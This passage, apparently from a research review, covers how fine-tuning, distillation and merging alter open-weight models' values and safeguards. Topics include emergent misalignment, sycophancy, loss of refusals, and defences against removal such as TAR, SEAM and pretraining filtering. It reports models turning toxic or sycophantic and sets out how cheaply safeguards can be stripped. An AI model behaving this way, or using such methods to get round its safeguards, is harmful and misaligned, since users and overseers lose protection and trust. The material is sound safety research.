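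They then asked 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy, while the one trained on the same amount of web text still answered that it was autocratic.

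The effect was strongest in Chinese but spread to other languages, especially Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese. It also survived the English post-training, which may help explain how official Chinese framing persisted in some of the Japanese and American derivatives that auditors tested.

Llama 2 was pretrained on relatively little Chinese text, so its original answers about Chinese politics, at least in Chinese, probably rested on little data. The fact that 6,400 articles overcame its pretraining is therefore probably weaker evidence against elasticity than it first appears. The same number of articles might change Qwen much less, but Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 and not with a Chinese model. Their main measure also counts how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so an 80% rate could include many slight shifts.

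### Changes that the modifier did not intend

#### Sports teams and politics

If models absorb associations from text, training them on one subject might also teach them opinions associated with it. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 100 examples each. One learned to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites, and the other learned to name teams from the South. Terry predicted that the first would become more liberal and the second more conservative.

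The prediction failed. On nine political questions, both fine-tuned models' answers shifted from the original's in similar ways, with no consistent partisan direction. Both expressed more support for abortion and for the right to bear arms. The original model rated its support for the immigration enforcement agency ICE at 5 out of 9, while both fine-tuned models often rated theirs at 0.

It isn't clear that these ratings represent opinions. When Terry asked the models to explain their most extreme ratings, they often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. One model that had rated its support for gay marriage at 1 then said the answer should have been 9. The training may only have taught the models to give opinions instead of declining, or made them less coherent. Terry did not train a third model on an unrelated preference, such as favourite colours, so the experiment can't show whether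 sport affected the ratings.

#### Emergent misalignment

A better-supported case is emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated subjects that OpenAI observed after training GPT-4o on bad car advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning models to write code with security flaws. The models began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions, and the effect was clearest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on flawed code presented as teaching material. The teaching-material result suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered, not the flaws themselves.

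In later tests, the effect was much less general than the first results implied. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They trained copies of each model on flawed code and, for comparison, on secure code, then had them complete 240 neutral sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on flawed code described hunting the person down with a gun.

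Only that DeepSeek model and the largest Qwen model became misaligned in both of two training runs. Three others did so in just one. Both consistently affected models had over 200 billion weights, far more than the models most hobbyists use. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original study's best-known figure, a 20% misalignment rate, came from eight questions that its researchers had selected because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open-weight models that found rates well below 1%.

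But flawed code seems to be a relatively weak trigger for misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite tests in which a 32-billion-weight Qwen model showed no misalignment after training on flawed code and about 42% after training on bad medical data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), a 70-billion-weight Llama model went from 0% to 40.7% misaligned answers after training on risky financial data. A low rate with one dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate with another.

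A single rate also conceals what kind of harm has increased. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate could have very different profiles. Fine-tuning on the same prompts with harmless answers produced almost none of these changes, so the bad answers were responsible. (Harmless fine-tuning can still weaken refusals, which is a separate problem.)

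Misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped earlier and had a model with at least 90% of the intended skill and no measurable misalignment. They also found that models that started better aligned deteriorated more, as elasticity would predict, though they caution that such models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. To avoid the problem, a modifier has to test for it during training, but people who fine-tune a model for a hobby or a small business may never ask it a question outside their subject.

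### Traits that pass between models

#### Subliminal learning

A student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that doesn't mention it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered with enthusiasm about cats.

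Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student further from the teacher overall. In their experiments with number sequences, a teacher's preference for an animal passed to a student trained on its numbers only when the two models shared a base or behaved very similarly. With one small Qwen model, the preference transferred for some animals and not others.

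*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that subliminal learning depends on training with LoRA, a type of adapter. In its tests, the effect disappeared when researchers retrained all of a model's weights. That would be an important limit for a theory of how networks learn, but it is less reassuring for the models on Hugging Face, because most people now modify language models with adapters.

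#### Distillation on ordinary tasks

Liu and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of training data than number sequences. They trained Llama teacher models, each to favour one group's opinions, and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller student models on each set of answers. In every combination, students of teachers with opposite opinions differed in their opinions in the same direction as their teachers.

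The teacher's opinions transferred even when the student came from a different model family, Qwen or OLMo, and even with mathematics, where students learned from full written solutions. Transfer therefore does not always require a shared base model. It was weaker in the Qwen student than in the others, and its strength there depended on how the teacher had acquired its opinions.

The result seems to conflict with CTGT's finding that DeepSeek's censorship did not pass to an American model through financial training, but differences in design could explain this. Liu and colleagues had just trained their teachers intensively on the opinions in question, and their students copied the teachers' answers, whereas CTGT's student wrote most of its own training text. They also compared pairs of students whose teachers held opposite views, which can reveal a small difference that a comparison with the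 original model would miss. Neither experiment shows how often ordinary distillation passes on opinions that matter.

#### Chains of models

People often modify models that others have already modified, so it matters whether a hidden trait fades with each step. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to prefer owls and had it produce number sequences. They discarded any output that contained words, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest, and repeated the process for ten generations.

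The first model mentioned owls in all its answers to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the next generation and then declined slowly, reaching 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers also measured how far each generation's internal activity had shifted in the direction that owl training produces. The tenth generation retained more than half of the first model's shift.

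A model could also keep the trait without showing it. All the training had used Qwen's default system prompt. When the researchers removed it, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still showed the shift. Adding that shift to the original model made it talk about owls, even without the default prompt. Similarly, the audits of Chinese derivatives found that a change of language or a typing error could bring back a base model's answers.

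Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because the first model's output mostly passed the filter. In a fourth chain, the first model wrote so many words that little usable data was left, and the trait disappeared. Every generation also started from the original weights. People who modify a derivative on Hugging Face usually start from its weights and add new data, so its traits might fade faster or more slowly than in the experiment.

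### Sycophancy in 30 model lineages

Nearly all these experiments use models that researchers made for the purpose. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) instead tracks models that developers had released, using 741 saved versions from 30 lineages. Each lineage runs from pretraining to a finished model, and some share a base.

The test measured whether a model gives in to pressure from a user. In one of its 240 questions, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict, which said the act was either wrong or acceptable. The user then disagreed, questioned the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. Comparing the second verdicts after disagreement with those after a neutral remark showed how much pressure alone had changed the model's answer. The researchers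 tested every question with both first verdicts, so a change could be an improvement or a mistake.

In most lineages, the model already gave in to users before post-training. Post-training mostly adjusted this tendency, typically raising or lowering it by about 11 percentage points. People often blame post-training for sycophancy because they think it rewards agreement. In OLMo-3 7B, however, the tendency rose sharply during a late phase of pretraining, when its developers added texts written as instructions and answers.

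Post-training determined which questions a model gave in on. Huang and Cai measured how well each earlier version predicted which questions the finished model would give in on, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). The base models typically scored 0.03. The last version before the final stage of training scored between 0.85 and 0.98 in lineages that branched from a shared base.

Post-training can make two models built on the same Llama base respond very differently to disagreement. When a user disagreed with one of the planted verdicts in the peanut case, the probability that the model would abandon it rose from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, an independent fine-tune, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's own version.

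Models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning, were an exception. Their base models predicted much more of the final pattern, with scores of 0.33 to 0.94. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning overrides earlier preferences more reliably than reward-based methods do.

### What applies to released derivatives

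The experiments support a rough division between what pretraining and post-training contribute. Pretraining seems to supply the general associations that nobody chose, such as whether "love" or "freedom" ranks higher or how a model describes a government in that government's language. Post-training supplies most refusals and much of the model's response to particular questions. The boundary is blurred because developers now put instruction-like material into late pretraining, and someone modifying a model can use a few thousand documents to change associations that pretraining had apparently fixed.

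Inherited values therefore last mainly where later training doesn't address them, or where the modifier uses a method that preserves them. A company that wants to change a derivative's views on a subject can probably do so with supervised examples, but it is hard to know which subjects to include. Perplexity's model shows that even a company looking for inherited views can leave them largely unchanged in another language.

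Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 14 billion weights. Hobbyists modify models of roughly this size, but results could differ for the largest open-weight releases. The contrast between Llama and Gemma, the rebound that Ji and colleagues measured, and emergent misalignment from flawed code all increased with model size within the ranges tested. Small-model experiments may therefore understate both inheritance and accidental change, though the evidence is too thin to say by how much.

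The reliance on survey items is a bigger limitation. A model that picks an option or a number may have learned a habit of answering rather than a view that would affect its advice, as the incoherent explanations in Terry's experiment illustrate. Liu and colleagues found that changes in survey opinions did not consistently track scores on three standard tests of social bias. Their training sets also contained little except opinions, whereas a typical derivative learns from a large collection of chats or code in which opinions are rare. The exaggeration did persist when they mixed in ordinary tasks. The survey experiments are therefore poor evidence of how partisan any published model is, though they are good evidence of how training methods work.

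Knowing which base model a derivative came from isn't enough to predict its behavior. Huang and Cai listed the fifth of questions on which an earlier version of Tülu 3, a 70-billion-weight model, gave in most under pressure. Of those questions, 90% were also on the finished model's list, compared with only 50% of those on a list from another model with the same base. Researchers need to test the derivative itself, or at least a version from late in its own training.

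## Experiments on safeguards lost by accident

Someone who fine-tunes a model to write product descriptions may find that it also answers dangerous requests its base model refused. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave influential early evidence of this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the fine-tuned models 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

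After one training pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection of mostly harmless instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo got the worst rating on 31.8% of the requests. The unmodified model's rate was 1.8%, but it was tested with different standing instructions, so the comparison is only approximate. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the weakest categories whichever harmless dataset the researchers used. Adding 250 examples of safe behaviour to Alpaca lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%).

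### How much damage harmless data does

Later experiments have found anything from almost no change to a near-total loss of refusals, even with the same model and data. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets. One was Alpaca, three covered electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity, and two contained harmful requests with compliant answers. Three automated jailbreaks succeeded 18.8% of the time against the original model, between 20.0% and 21.7% against the four versions trained on harmless or professional material, and 42.5% and 61.7% against the two trained on harmful requests.

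The percentages imply 80 requests per jailbreak. The largest increase from the first four datasets is therefore seven more successes in 240 tests, which could be due to chance.

Pandey and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tended to succeed more often when the training data had longer answers, more toxic language, more negative requests, more varied vocabulary in the requests and less varied vocabulary in the answers. Similarity in meaning between request and answer made no difference. But six datasets are too few to support firm conclusions, and the toxicity result mostly reflects the difference between the two harmful datasets and the rest. The legal requests were less toxic than Alpaca's, yet the model trained on them was slightly more vulnerable. The reported significance levels also match a sample of 18, apparently because the analysis counted each dataset once per jailbreak. If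 each dataset were counted only once, correlations of this size (about 0.7 at most) would not be statistically significant.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, got a much worse result with the same Llama model. After they retrained all its weights on just 100 Alpaca examples, its compliance rate on harmful requests rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they trained an adapter instead, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. Two versions that had complied with no harmful requests complied with 85.7% and 59.6% of them after full retraining on 100 examples.

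Part of this damage was a general loss of ability. Full retraining on 100 examples lowered the Llama model's score on a general-knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples it scored 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and few modifiers would knowingly publish such a model. Qwen2.5 7B illustrates accidental loss better, because its knowledge score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% after 100 examples, while its compliance rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

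The difference between full retraining and adapters probably explains much of the disagreement with Pandey and colleagues, who also stopped training early. Most people now modify language models with adapters, so the lower figures may be closer to what happens in ordinary practice. But adapters do not reliably protect a model, especially a small one.

### The same lessons in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, also used adapters, and some of their models changed drastically. They generated 1,000 English questions and answers, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and machine-translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then fine-tuned a smaller and a larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 4 billion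 weights. Including repeated runs and the six originals, they tested 357 models on 440 unsafe requests, in English and in the training language.

The table gives compliance rates before and after fine-tuning for the smallest model in each family.

| Model | Training language | Requests in English | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same test |
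| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% → 38.4% | Same test |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% → 69.8% | Same test |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% → 72.5% | 65.7% → 43.0% |
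| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% → 36.5% | 42.3% → 4.8% |

Training on translations of the same harmless material made Gemma much more compliant with unsafe requests and Qwen less so. After training in Hindi, the small Llama model complied with more unsafe requests in English and fewer in Hindi. The larger models generally changed less, but testing only in English could miss a serious change in them too. After training in Portuguese, the 4-billion-weight Gemma complied with four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese, while its compliance in English generally fell after training in other languages.

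Some of these changes may have little to do with safeguards. The smallest Qwen model also answered fewer harmless requests after training, so it may have deteriorated in general. The original models usually complied less in other languages than in English, and a model that becomes more fluent in Portuguese may answer more Portuguese requests of every kind. Translation quality was a problem for Irish, where reviewers judged 17% of the sampled training examples inaccurate. The researchers also trained fairly aggressively, but a gentler setup still raised the small Gemma's compliance with English requests from 30.2% to between 36.8% and 44.8%.

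### An audit of published models

These experiments show what fine-tuning can do, but not what has happened to the models people download. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested 14 published models with 1 to 2 billion weights. They began with about 2,700 derivatives of four popular base models on Hugging Face and cut the list to about 1,300 with a keyword filter. They then used a language model to score each description on whether it documented the model's task, training method, data and safety. They picked a varied set by hand from the best-documented models and kept two lineages, with nine models from the Llama 3.2 1B family and five from the Qwen3 1.7B family.

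The sample is therefore neither random nor limited to accidents. Two of the 14 models are the original instruction-following models, used as the baseline, and another is the Llama model before Meta's post-training. The other 11 are derivatives, which include coding assistants and models that operate other software, but also one with its refusals deliberately removed and one trained on harmful data.

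Han and Takahashi scored resistance to unsafe requests from 0 to 100. The original Llama scored 55.8, and the other eight models in its family averaged 50.9, which is 4.9 points lower. Excluding the pretrained model and the one with its refusals removed, the other six averaged 3.3 points below the original, and one model accounted for most of that difference. The remaining five ranged from 5.7 points below the original to 6.2 above it. The Qwen derivatives averaged 0.7 points higher than their original.

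A model's stated purpose was a poor guide to its safety. A Qwen coding model lost 13.5 points on safety, while the Qwen model trained on harmful data lost only 2.7. A third Qwen derivative, trained to operate other software, gained 18.5 points on safety, but its score for accepting harmless requests fell by almost 30. The Qwen derivatives lost an average of 20 points on that second score. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model refuse more or less than intended.

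The scores are rough, since the three AI judges were unanimous on only 22.4% of the answers. Every model also received the same standing instructions to refuse unsafe requests, which may have hidden some losses. The Llama derivative with its refusals removed lost only 1.9 points, so the audit probably wasn't very sensitive to missing refusals.

### Repairing a model afterwards

Han and Takahashi also tried to repair the models without further training, using roughly the reverse of abliteration. They compared an original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, converted the difference into a small change to its weights, and applied that change to every derivative in the same family.

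The version of the patch they emphasise raised the average safety score by 8.5 points for the Llama models and 3.5 for the Qwen models, taking both groups above their originals. It also raised both groups' refusal rates on harmless requests by about two points. Averaged over safety, cybersecurity, needless refusals and general ability, it recovered about 55% of what the Llama group had lost and 36% of what the Qwen group had lost, though three of the Llama models got worse overall.

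The results were also mixed in larger models. Llama derivatives with 8 billion weights gained only 1.3 points in safety. Qwen derivatives with 27 billion weights gained 5.6 points, but their acceptance rate for harmless requests fell by 7.6 points. The researchers built and evaluated the patch with different prompts from the same 15 public tests, so it may work less well on unfamiliar requests. In some groups of models, using one judge's verdicts instead of the majority's could turn the measured gain into a loss.

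A little retraining can also restore safeguards. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring compliance with harmful requests back to zero in models whose safeguards had been damaged by training on 100 harmless examples. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

Neither kind of repair distinguishes safeguards lost by accident from those removed on purpose. If a modifier deliberately relaxed a model's refusals for a poison control centre, for example, a patch taken from the original model would restore the developer's original refusals along with any other safeguards lost by mistake.

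### What a merge takes from its parents

Merging can change a model's safeguards without any training. In the simplest method, each weight in the new model is a weighted sum of the corresponding weights in its parents:

θ_merge = α × θ_A + (1 − α) × θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the parents' weights, and α is model A's share. Suppose A and B come from a base model in which a certain weight is 0.40. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.60 in A and lowered it to 0.36 in B. An equal merge (α = 0.5) gives 0.48. Even with equal shares, the merged weight moves from the base value towards A's because A had changed more. A real merge repeats this for billions of weights, and the resulting behaviour need not be halfway between the parents' behaviour.

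In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods and found that they passed on unsafe behaviour as well as expertise. Including safety data in the merging process helped. A merged model may also be safe if its parent models are. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) combined five specialised Llama 2 models in all ten possible pairs, at two model sizes. None of the merges complied with plainly worded harmful requests, although they did inherit weaknesses to jailbreaks from their common base model.

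Merging a model with one that never had safeguards can weaken its own. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-following versions of Gemma and Qwen with their own pretrained versions. As the pretrained share increased, scores for avoiding toxic text fell towards the pretrained models' level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk because the pretrained model is already public. This may overlook that a merge could follow instructions better than the pretrained model while refusing less often than the instruction-following version.

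In another experiment, merging preserved most refusals but eliminated a different safety skill. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of a small Gemma model. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical requests with 77% accuracy but refused only 0.8% of jailbreak attempts. The other learned to refuse 88% of the attempts but could barely grade. When the two were merged in equal parts by four standard methods, the resulting models refused between 81% and 85% of the attempts, but their grading accuracy was at most 12.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four grades.

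As in the arithmetic example, the parent that had changed more had more influence. Training to refuse had changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much as training to grade. But this may not be the whole explanation, because when Choudhary and colleagues trained both parents on equal amounts of data, three of the four merging methods still lost nearly all the grading skill. The fourth kept some of it, reaching 20% accuracy, but then refused only 29% of the attempts. Someone who merges a model trained to refuse with one trained to grade could therefore get a model that does neither well, depending on the merging method, which seems a purely technical choice.

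The same arithmetic can also preserve or restore a model's safeguards. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a fine-tuned model with its weights from before fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the new task. Thakkar et al. (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-Offs in LLMs*, recovered much of the safety that Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance had lost, while keeping all or nearly all of their expertise.

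### Why refusals give way

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations of how harmless training damages safeguards. Safety training may be shallow, mainly affecting the first few words of an answer, so that a small change is enough to turn "I'm sorry" into "Sure". Some harmless data may resemble compliance with harmful requests and teach the model a general habit of answering. Any further training may also move a model's weights away from the region where its safeguards work. Another possible explanation, compatible with all three, is elasticity, the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour.

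If safety training is shallow, a model that has stopped refusing should still recognise harmful requests and recover easily. The ten examples that restored refusals are good evidence for this. Guo and colleagues also made their two damaged Llama models begin every answer with an apology, without changing the weights. Compliance fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. This is weaker evidence, because a refusal is the natural way to continue after an apology. They also copied the original model's final-layer activity into the retrained model, which restored 97% of its leaning towards refusal. That result is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the final layer feeds almost directly into the choice of the next word.

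Fine-tuning data weakens safeguards more when it resembles compliance with harmful requests, but it can weaken them without that resemblance. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful training data. Compliance still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for randomly chosen examples. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, trained models to answer harmless requests that they tended to refuse. This could also weaken refusals of harmful requests, depending on what the model learned from the examples. The original model refused requests in two of the training sets about equally often (91% and 94%), yet the versions trained on them complied with 69% and 5% of harmful requests. In the second set, a superficial feature let the model learn a narrow exception instead of a general habit of answering.

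That finding matters for people who retrain a model because it is too cautious. A hospital might train one to answer legitimate questions about overdoses and unintentionally teach it to answer questions it should refuse. But Wang, Hu and colleagues designed their data to produce the effect, and they found much less damage from ordinary harmless datasets.

General drift, in the sense of random movement, fits the evidence least well. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safeguards, while changing a random 3% had almost no effect. Hawkins and colleagues found that training in English changed the internal activity of five of their six models more than training in other languages did, but often changed their compliance least. The direction of the change therefore seems to matter more than its size.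 Drift in a looser sense probably contributes when training is heavy enough to damage a model's general knowledge as well.

The experiments suggest that refusals are easily lost because they depend on a small part of what the model has learned, and that training on data resembling compliance removes them faster. Most of the evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so the results could be different for larger ones.

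### Values that nobody chose

A company might fine-tune the small Gemma model on harmless Portuguese text to serve customers in Brazil. In the experiment by Hawkins and colleagues, similar training more than tripled the model's compliance with unsafe Portuguese requests. The new behaviour reflects neither party's considered values, because Google trained the model to refuse such requests and the company only wanted better Portuguese. If the model had instead begun refusing harmless questions, that would not show that the company wanted a stricter policy either.

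The company might not notice either change. In the experiment by Pandey and colleagues, even the versions trained on harmful data kept nearly the same scores on general tests. Hawkins and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in ability and changes in compliance. To find out what had changed, the company would have to test both the original and the new version with harmful and harmless requests, in every language its customers use. If it kept the new behaviour after seeing the results, it would be doing so knowingly.

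Most counts of uncensored models miss accidental losses, because a modifier who doesn't know that a model has stopped refusing has no reason to label it uncensored. Nobody has tested a random sample of ordinary derivatives on Hugging Face, so the number with weakened safeguards is unknown.

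## Tests of safeguards designed to survive modification

Ordinary safety training isn't designed to withstand later modification, so even harmless fine-tuning can damage it. Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive deliberate attempts to remove them. The most durable so far keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but this does little to protect dispositions such as fairness or political neutrality.

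### Durability as a cost

If enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues say, a safeguard's durability depends on how much a modifier must spend to undo it. A graph could plot the model's performance on dangerous tasks against the modifier's spending on data, computing and skilled help. The curve would rise almost at once if the safeguard were weak, but stay low until the modifier had spent a great deal if it were strong.

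A claim that a model "resists" fine-tuning is therefore informative only if it specifies how much fine-tuning the model resists. Fine-tuning proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a batch of examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion weights for up to 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, different fine-tuning budgets compare as follows.

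| Steps | Time on two chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 minutes | $1 |
| 500 | 51 minutes | $5 |
| 10,000 | 17 hours | $102 |

A developer could truthfully say that a safeguard resists 100 training steps even if it collapsed after 400 more, which would take about 40 minutes and cost about $4. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run more.

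Data can cost far more than computing. O'Brien and colleagues drew on hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to produce. They suggest that collecting good training data on a dangerous subject could cost a modifier tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. They add that nobody has a good understanding of how the effort put into such data affects the result.

Only one person or team has to pay to remove a safeguard. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide potential modifiers into four groups, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organisations with resources like a developer's. They stress that a skilled team can remove a safeguard and publish the result for everyone else. If a team spent $50,000 and 10,000 people downloaded its model, the cost would be $5 per user. The largest open-weight models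 have some protection because few people have the hardware to fine-tune or even run them.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training only makes a model unwilling to answer certain requests, and the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. The training does little harm to general ability, though it causes some needless refusals.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's researchers retrained it to comply with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its scores on general tests, including one of graduate-level science, held up. This is consistent with the high compliance rates of published uncensored models. Refusal training on its own is among the least durable safeguards.

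### Training a model to resist retraining

A more ambitious approach prepares a model to withstand hostile fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes two such defences.

One of them, called TAR, repeatedly simulates an attack during training. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, training tries to minimise

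harm after a simulated attack + λ × error on ordinary tasks

The number λ sets how much weight ordinary usefulness gets. If λ is too low, the model may become hard to misuse mainly because it is bad at everything.

The other defence, SEAM, is designed to make a model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm. Every training example pushes the model's weights in some direction. SEAM shapes the model so that the direction that improves harmful answers is roughly opposite to the direction that improves useful ones.

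A third technique, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text. It is one of the "unlearning" methods, which try to suppress knowledge a model already has.

Tests of these safeguards have been disappointing. Casper and colleagues note that people who propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas the best defence tested by outsiders lasted only several hundred fine-tuning steps. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one step can use many examples. At 16 examples per step, 500 steps would use 8,000. But several hundred steps still take little compute, and Tse and colleagues cite unlearning methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues reported that simple attacks also defeated much of the protection from TAR and SEAM, raising rates of harmful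 answers from mostly under 10% to between 16% and 96%.

These defences also impair a model's general abilities more than refusal training does. According to Casper and colleagues, methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. Kuo and colleagues found that TAR and SEAM generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions.

These safeguards probably fail partly because developers train them against a narrow range of simulated attacks, and a real modifier can choose a different one. Another likely reason is that the dangerous knowledge remains in the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against simulated attacks for much longer, or during pretraining, might work better, but they also say that post-training may be unable to remove some kinds of knowledge.

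### Keeping knowledge out of pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from acquiring dangerous knowledge at all. They trained several models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), using unfiltered text for one and removing documents related to biological threats before training the others.

Their software searched every document for terms on a blocklist and accepted any document with fewer than two of them, which cleared more than 90% of the text. The strictest version of the filter discarded everything else. A milder version used a small language model to review the flagged documents from the last part of training and restored those it judged harmless, which roughly halved the amount of text discarded at that stage. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

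The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge. Many of the original questions could be answered using shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model assessed each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format, and their scores on unrelated tests did not fall.

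The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much training as models protected by circuit breaking could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid the circuit breaking. Filtering may therefore also withstand fine-tuning that accidentally weakens refusals.

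This is the best evidence that a safeguard can survive modification, but the people who built the defence also chose the attacks, and they acknowledge that stronger ones probably exist. Their models were small, had no training as chatbots and were less capable than other models of their size. Larger models may learn more from whatever a filter misses. Casper and O'Brien were leading authors on both *Deep Ignorance* and the review that describes filtering as promising, so the review is not independent support.

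#### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues built a test of 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking blocked many of these answers, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the information.

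How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues expect it to provide limited extra help to someone who has already found the right paper, since that person could simply read it. An AI agent that searches the web for itself is more worrying, although it may search less well if the model knows nothing about the subject, just as human novices search a field less well than experts. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

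#### When filtering does little

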